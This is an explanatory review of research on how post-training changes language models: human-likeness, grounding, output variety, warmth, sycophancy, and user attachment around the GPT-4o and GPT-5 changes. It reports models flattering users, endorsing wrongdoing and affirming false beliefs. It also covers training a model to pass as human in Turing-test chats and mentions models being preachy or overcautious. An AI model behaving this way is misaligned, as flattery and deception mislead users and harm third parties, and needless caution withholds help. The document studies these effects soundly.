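"Human-like" can mean that a model sounds like a person or that it predicts what people do. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) measured the second in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments, with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people.

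In one experiment, participants decided whether strings of letters were English words, and one rejected "seaplane". A model reads the transcript up to that point and assigns a probability *p* to the participant's actual response. Its score is −log *p*, and lower is better. A model that gave this mistake a 10% chance would score 2.3, while one that gave the correct answer a higher probability, leaving 1% for the mistake, would score 4.6.

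Binz and colleagues compared pre-trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with their post-trained versions. They measured the differences using Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. The post-trained models were worse at predicting people than their pre-trained counterparts, by an average *d* of 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step. By convention, even 0.2 is a small effect, but the direction was the same in almost every comparison.

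The gap also grew in newer models. For instruction-tuned models, it was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The pre-trained models got better at predicting people over the same period.

This may be partly because post-trained models are more certain of their answers, while people are inconsistent. But the models' most likely answers also matched people's responses less often than before post-training. Greater certainty alone would not cause that, so the training must also have changed which answers were most likely. The gap was largest in experiments on reasoning and language, perhaps because post-training teaches models to give correct answers where people often make mistakes.

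These results don't measure conversational quality, since nobody talked to the models or judged their replies. A good assistant should recognize "seaplane" as a word, and a model that predicts people will know it too can still be pleasant to talk to. The experiment also measured post-training as a whole, so the growing gap can't be attributed to safety training specifically.

### Questions and acknowledgements

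In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) studied grounding acts, which build common ground between speakers. People often check that they have understood each other before giving advice, by asking what someone meant, asking for more detail or just saying "I see". The term is unrelated to LaMDA's groundedness score, which concerns factual sources.

One study used 300 real conversations from emotional support chats, English lessons and attempts to persuade someone to donate to charity. For each message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, GPT-3.5 wrote an alternative based on the conversation up to that point. GPT-4 then classified the human and model messages. On average, GPT-3.5 was 77.5% less likely than people to use a grounding act.

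The table shows how often each type appeared in the emotional support chats. The team tested Mistral, an open model, with and without preference training. The last row shows GPT-3.5 with a prompt intended to close the gap.

| Writer | Follow-up questions | Acknowledgements | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.9% | 12.9% | 3.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.8% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 12.3% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
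| Mistral, supervised | 20.0% | 12.1% | 0.5% |
| Mistral, with DPO | 16.0% | 19.1% | 0.9% |
| GPT-3.5, with prompt | 42.3% | 2.5% | 1.2% |

In one chat, a person said their friends at work were upset with them for taking a new job. The human supporter asked whether the person was happy about the new position. GPT-3.5 wrote that it could understand why the person felt down and began to reassure them.

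The gap in acknowledgements is partly a result of the scoring. A message counted as an acknowledgement only if it did nothing else, so a model that said "I understand" and then gave three sentences of advice got no credit. The gap in questions is harder to explain this way, although GPT-4 assigned each message only one label and could have missed questions at the end of long replies.

Shaikh and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning doesn't improve these habits and preference training erodes them. The Mistral results in the table support this only weakly, because with DPO the drop in follow-up questions is within the margin of error and acknowledgements became more common.

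None of these comparisons isolates the effect of safety training, which might even lead models to ask more clarifying questions. Such questions can reveal whether someone in distress is in danger, so a developer could reasonably train a model to ask more of them.

### Restoring variety and human-likeness

Prompting can restore some of the behaviour that post-training suppresses. Shaikh and colleagues' prompt made GPT-3.5 ask follow-up questions in 42.3% of its messages, compared with 27.9% for humans. That may be too many, since a chatbot that keeps asking questions can be as irritating as one that never asks any. The prompt had little effect on acknowledgements.

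Zhang and colleagues propose countering mode collapse by asking the model for several answers at once. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI (2026)* gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each. Software can then choose one at random, weighted by those probabilities. This requires no further training, so the model must still have been able to produce the less typical jokes.

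The probabilities may not be why Verbalized Sampling works. *No Single Best Model for Diversity (2026)* compares the method with asking a model to list all the answers it can think of. On questions with many possible answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of the answers in up to 100 attempts with the simple request and 78% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 92% and 89%, respectively.

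West and Potts found that post-trained models spread their numbers much more evenly when asked for ten random numbers in one reply, perhaps because a model that can see its earlier answers can avoid repeating them. The sequences still weren't random, because they usually contained no repeats, whereas a typical random sequence of this kind contains about three.

Rewording a prompt can also make replies look more varied than they are. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write metaphors as a poet known for startling imagery, the spread of one model's replies in embedding space rose by 66%. But the effective number of ideas across all the models rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not a significant increase.

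Binz and colleagues described each participant's age, nationality, education and other details before the transcript, but this barely changed the models' predictions of individual people. Further training worked much better. They found that Centaur, a model fine-tuned on transcripts from an earlier version of their dataset, predicted people better than its starting model on experiments it had not seen, with an average *d* of 0.28. Post-training can therefore make a model more human-like in this sense if that is its purpose. But Centaur was trained to imitate participants in experiments, so the result doesn't show that a helpful and safe assistant could keep the same ability.

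Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, trained models to sound human. They began with transcripts of Turing tests, in which a judge chats with a person and a machine and guesses which is which. GPT-5 listed the features that seemed to give the human away, and the team reduced these to 16 traits. A dialogue's score is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{16} w_i a_i + b$$

where *a<sub>i</sub>* is GPT-5's rating of trait *i* from 1 to 5. The team chose the weights *w<sub>i</sub>* and the constant *b* so that the score separated human from machine dialogues as well as possible.

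Short, casual replies had the largest positive weight (1.37), followed by typos and informal grammar (0.71). Ending a chat impatiently raised the score slightly, while natural, idiomatic phrasing lowered it. The score measures success at passing for a person in a text chat, which is different from being pleasant to talk to.

Hasan and colleagues took Qwen2.5-14B, which had already been through ordinary post-training, and used DPO to train it to prefer higher-scoring dialogues. In the test, 69 people played doctors, chatted with pairs of models playing patients, and said which seemed more human. Across 326 comparisons, the DPO-trained model won 61.8% of the time, the original model 53.6% and GPT-4o mini 34.3%.

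Each win rate combines comparisons with both of the other models, so it doesn't show how often the trained version beat the untrained one directly. The eight-point difference is also small enough to be due to chance. Scores on two tests of emotional intelligence changed little, but Hasan and colleagues did not check whether the model had become less safe.

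## Warmth, accuracy and attachment to chatbots, 2023 to 2026

Researchers have also tested the reverse, whether training models to be more pleasant makes them less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to be warmer and found that they then made more factual errors. Companies also made their chatbots warmer or colder while millions of people were using them. Those changes had no control group, but users' reactions give some idea of how much they care about warmth.

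### Making five models warmer

Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 replies to sound warmer. They told GPT-4o to preserve every factual detail but use caring language, validate the user's feelings and write as if to a trusted friend. The instructions are in an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). The team checked 50 of the rewritten replies against the originals.

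They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and four open models, all of which had already had ordinary post-training, on the warmer replies. They measured warmth by using GPT-2 to calculate whether a reply was more probable after words like "My friend said" or "The stranger said". Human raters also found the fine-tuned models warmer.

The test questions covered trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. In some versions, the user also expressed a feeling or a mistaken belief. GPT-4o marked more than 400,000 answers, and the team checked a sample of its marks against human judgements.

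Oxford Internet Institute (2026) published some of the replies. When asked whether the Apollo moon landings were real, an original model answered yes and called the evidence overwhelming. The warm version replied that it was important to acknowledge that opinions differed.

### How many more errors

The warm models' error rates were higher than the original models' by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, Ibrahim and colleagues estimated an average increase of 7.43 points. Relative to the original error rates, the average increase was 60.3%.

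Accounts of the study often confuse percentage increases with percentage-point increases. If a model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, 10% more mistakes would make 22, while an increase of 10 percentage points would make 30. The paper's abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 percentage points, but the Oxford Internet Institute announced it as "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes". The abstract's range presumably describes particular models and types of message, since the average increase was below 10 percentage points on all four tasks.

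The gap between the warm and original models depended on what else the user wrote:

| User's message | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 |
| Question and deference to the model | 5.2 |
| Question and any emotion | 8.9 |
| Question and sadness | 11.9 |
| Question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| Question, false belief and emotion | 12.1 |

The warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a false belief. But most of the 11-point gap on these questions isn't due to sycophancy, because the warm models also made more errors when the user expressed no belief. The gap on those plain questions was an estimated 6.8 points in the statistical model behind the last two rows, so the false belief added only about four points.

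Most of this would not have shown up on standard tests. The warm models did about as well as the originals on school mathematics and a broad test of knowledge, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. The warm models' replies were shorter on average, but adjusting for length reduced the average gap only to 6.99 points.

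### What the cold versions show

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the training examples are meant to teach. To test for this, Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Depending on the test, these cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Since training on the same conversations with a similar procedure did no comparable damage, the warm style probably caused the extra errors.

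A model doesn't have to be cold to be accurate. Two of the three original models were about as accurate as the versions trained to be cold, and only Llama-70b became noticeably more accurate when it was made colder. The loss of accuracy came from making ordinary assistants warmer.

The effect may also have come from this method of training for warmth. The rewritten replies validated the user's feelings, and a model could easily learn from them to validate the user's beliefs too. The researchers suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, but they did not test this. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) pursues a similar idea by pairing disagreeable user messages with warm, calming replies. Cheung and Yang also found that ordinary warmth training made models easier to trick into producing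 harmful output, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues saw no change in how often models refused plainly harmful requests.

Asking for warmth in a system prompt instead of fine-tuning for it had smaller and less consistent effects. The prompt still lowered accuracy by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b when the user expressed a false belief.

The experiment shows that trying to make a stiff model friendlier could make it less accurate, but not that training a model to be accurate makes it less friendly. The raters judged only how warm the replies were, so no one measured whether people enjoyed talking to the warm models more.

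### Why people rate flattery highly

A model can be friendly without agreeing with the user, and an experiment on advice separated friendliness from agreement. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did.

One set of tests used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Reddit users had judged every poster to be at fault, but the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases. The Decoder describes one example in which someone left their rubbish hanging from a tree in a park without bins. The top Reddit reply said that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up commendable and said it was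 unfortunate that the park had no bins.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined being in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds.

| Effect of an approving reply, compared with a disapproving one | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
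|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +43% to +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −21% to −28% | −10% |

People also rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats, they were 13% more willing to use the approving model again.

In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, some replies sounded like a close friend and others like a machine. The friendly tone had no significant effect on how people rated the replies' quality, whether they would return, or how right they felt. People gave higher ratings because the replies approved of them, so a model that stayed warm but stopped flattering people might still lose popularity.

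The comparison probably exaggerates how much people dislike honest advice. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues (2025) explain that they told the disapproving chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". An honest adviser would often say something between that and approval. The study had no neutral condition because people tended to take neutral replies as approval. Considering how harsh the disapproving chatbot was, the difference in ratings is quite small, about half a point on a seven-point scale in the live chats.

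The live chats are also weaker evidence that flattery misled people. Nobody had established who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts, so some of those who became more convinced they were right may have been correct.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had the same problem when it trained ChatGPT on users' immediate reactions. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced their anger or doubts. The company changed the system prompt two days later to limit the damage, then began restoring the previous version on April 28.

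OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's usual checks did not stop the release. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but the company had no specific test for sycophancy before release and went with the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision.

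In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The episode fits Cheng and colleagues' findings well, but it doesn't show how much of the change came from the new reward, because OpenAI had altered several things at once. Cheng and colleagues tested a version from November 2024, so GPT-4o was already flattering people before the update.

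### Replika, GPT-5 and grief

Making a chatbot less intimate or less flattering can upset people attached to it. In February 2023, the companion app Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about children. The change also affected adult subscribers in other countries, and some took it as a romantic rejection.

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable", according to Dataconomy (2025). Many users found the new model cold. Thousands joined the #Keep4o campaign, as The Decoder reports, and OpenAI soon made GPT-4o available again.

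*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study of both episodes by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues. They analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products, comparing the 30 days before each update with the 30 days after. Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Users wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. About 20% of the posts expressing this kind of loss on the Replika forum, and 15% on the ChatGPT forum, also mentioned mental health, with words like "depressed" or "can't cope".

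These figures describe posts, so they can't show what share of all users felt this way. People who are upset about an update have more reason to post, and those who use Reddit may be unusually heavy chatbot users. The Replika update also removed a feature people were using, without warning, so the reaction is weak evidence of how people would respond to a modest change in tone.

An experiment in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) gives better evidence that coldness itself can cause distress. Users of AI companions mourned more when a companion became colder. Offering to restore the original companion reduced the harm, but users who received the offer still had an average mourning score of 39, compared with 16 for users whose app had not changed.

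### Was GPT-5 worse to talk to?

The backlash came from people who knew which model they were using and had lost access to one they liked. To remove that influence, Surge AI, which sells training data and human evaluations to AI developers, ran a blind comparison. In 850 conversations, 490 paid evaluators wrote prompts on personal topics, such as venting or asking for sensitive advice, and compared replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5.

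They preferred GPT-4o 48% of the time and GPT-5 43% of the time, with the rest tied. This isn't a clear preference, although Surge AI calls it one. Excluding ties, GPT-4o won about 53% of comparisons, and a gap at least this large would occur about 13% of the time if people had no preference overall.

Evaluators noted sycophancy in 9% of GPT-4o's replies and 2% of GPT-5's, and GPT-5 was at most slightly less popular in a blind test. Evaluators found GPT-4o more natural and sometimes more emotionally intelligent, but GPT-5 better at inviting further conversation. They flagged more than half of each model's replies as robotic.

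Neither this test nor the backlash isolates the effect of reducing sycophancy. GPT-5 was a new model, which OpenAI had also trained with safe completions, and people who missed GPT-4o may have missed its creative writing as much as its warmth.

OpenAI responded by making GPT-5 warmer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*, the model would say things like "good question" more often, and internal tests showed no increase in flattery. A test for flattery might not detect the factual errors that Ibrahim and colleagues found in their warm models.

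When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's final retirement, it wrote that by January 2026 only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That could be hundreds of thousands of people, and the figure leaves out anyone who preferred GPT-4o but didn't switch back to it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that the model's retirement in February led to more protests, partly because users found its replacement cold.

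### Changes for users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 to respond better to people who showed signs of psychosis, suicidal thoughts or an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing example replies, rating the model's safety or giving advice. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports three kinds of result.

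| Type of conversation | Acceptable replies in automated tests, August to October | Fewer undesired replies in real use | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania or delusions | 27% to 92% | 65% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% to 91% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% to 97% | about 80% | 42% |

The automated tests show the largest improvement, but OpenAI built them around difficult cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August version was bound to score poorly. Clinicians saw a smaller improvement, even though they compared the new model with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already described as worse than the first GPT-5 in mental health emergencies. They also disagreed with each other about 23% to 29% of the time.

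OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The two groups partly overlap. With the 500 million weekly users that the company had reported in April 2025, 0.15% would be 750,000 people.

The new replies are meant to be warm as well as safe. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says they like talking to AIs more than real people. The model thanks them, says it is there to add to the good things people give them, and asks what makes talking to it feel easier. Unlike BlenderBot's non sequiturs, this reply stays on the subject. But OpenAI published no ratings from users in these situations, so it is unclear whether they felt supported or rebuffed.

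The update coincided with a small loss of factual accuracy. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of correct answers on a test of about 4,000 short factual questions fell from 46% to 44%, while the hallucination rate rose from 49% to 52%. This resembles the effect of warmth training, but OpenAI doesn't say what caused the decline, and the update may have included unrelated changes.

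OpenAI did ask about users' preferences after a later safety measure. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. Across several conversations, the notes raised the rate of safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% when the user might harm someone else. In everyday chats, people showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes. As with BlenderBot's filters, this result doesn't show how people feel about the more cautious replies, because the system uses the notes only when there is a serious safety concern.

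### How far to trust users' preferences

If a good conversation is one that people want to continue, users are the best judges of it, and the flattering model in Cheng and colleagues' experiments was better. Sara Megan Kay, who calls her AI companion her husband, told Axios that most people like her know what they are getting into. "We're lonely, not stupid," she said (*AI companions are filling the human connection gaps*, 2026). Comfort is a legitimate reason to talk to a chatbot, and De Freitas argues that attachment to an AI can make people more resilient.

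Developers also have reasons to be modest about overruling users. OpenAI, for example, has changed ChatGPT's tone too often to claim convincingly that it knows better than every user what a good conversation is. It has acknowledged that its models could be preachy and overly cautious, and its *Model Release Notes* for early 2026 include one update to make ChatGPT more conversational, another to make it more measured and a third to remove unnecessary caveats.

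However, participants could judge only what they could see. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, they often described the flattering model as objective, fair or honest, so they misunderstood what they were rating. The researchers told people in the live study about the model's assigned stance only after collecting the ratings, and did not ask them to rate it again. The satisfaction ratings that Nahar and colleagues collected for false answers have the same limitation.

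Some of the harm also falls on people other than the user, so user satisfaction doesn't reflect it. In letters to the other person in their dispute, 75% of participants who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

Harm to the users themselves is harder to establish. Researchers at Aalto University found more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts in Replika users' Reddit posts than in comparison groups' posts, according to HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*. But people often turn to a companion app because they are lonely or grieving, which could explain at least part of the difference.

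According to Fast Company, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that it would be bad if people felt better after talking to ChatGPT but were unknowingly nudged away from their longer-term well-being, "however they define it". Under this standard, users still judge what is good for them, but they do so some time after the conversation. A developer could apply it by asking people weeks later whether a conversation had helped, or by asking them to rate a reply again once they know whether it was true, but none of the studies here did either.

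OpenAI now lets users adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm, which suits different tastes better than any single default. But some of the models that Ibrahim and colleagues tested became less accurate when a system prompt asked for warmth. If ChatGPT's settings have a similar effect, people who choose a warmer tone may also get more errors, and they can't weigh that tradeoff unless OpenAI publishes accuracy figures for each setting.
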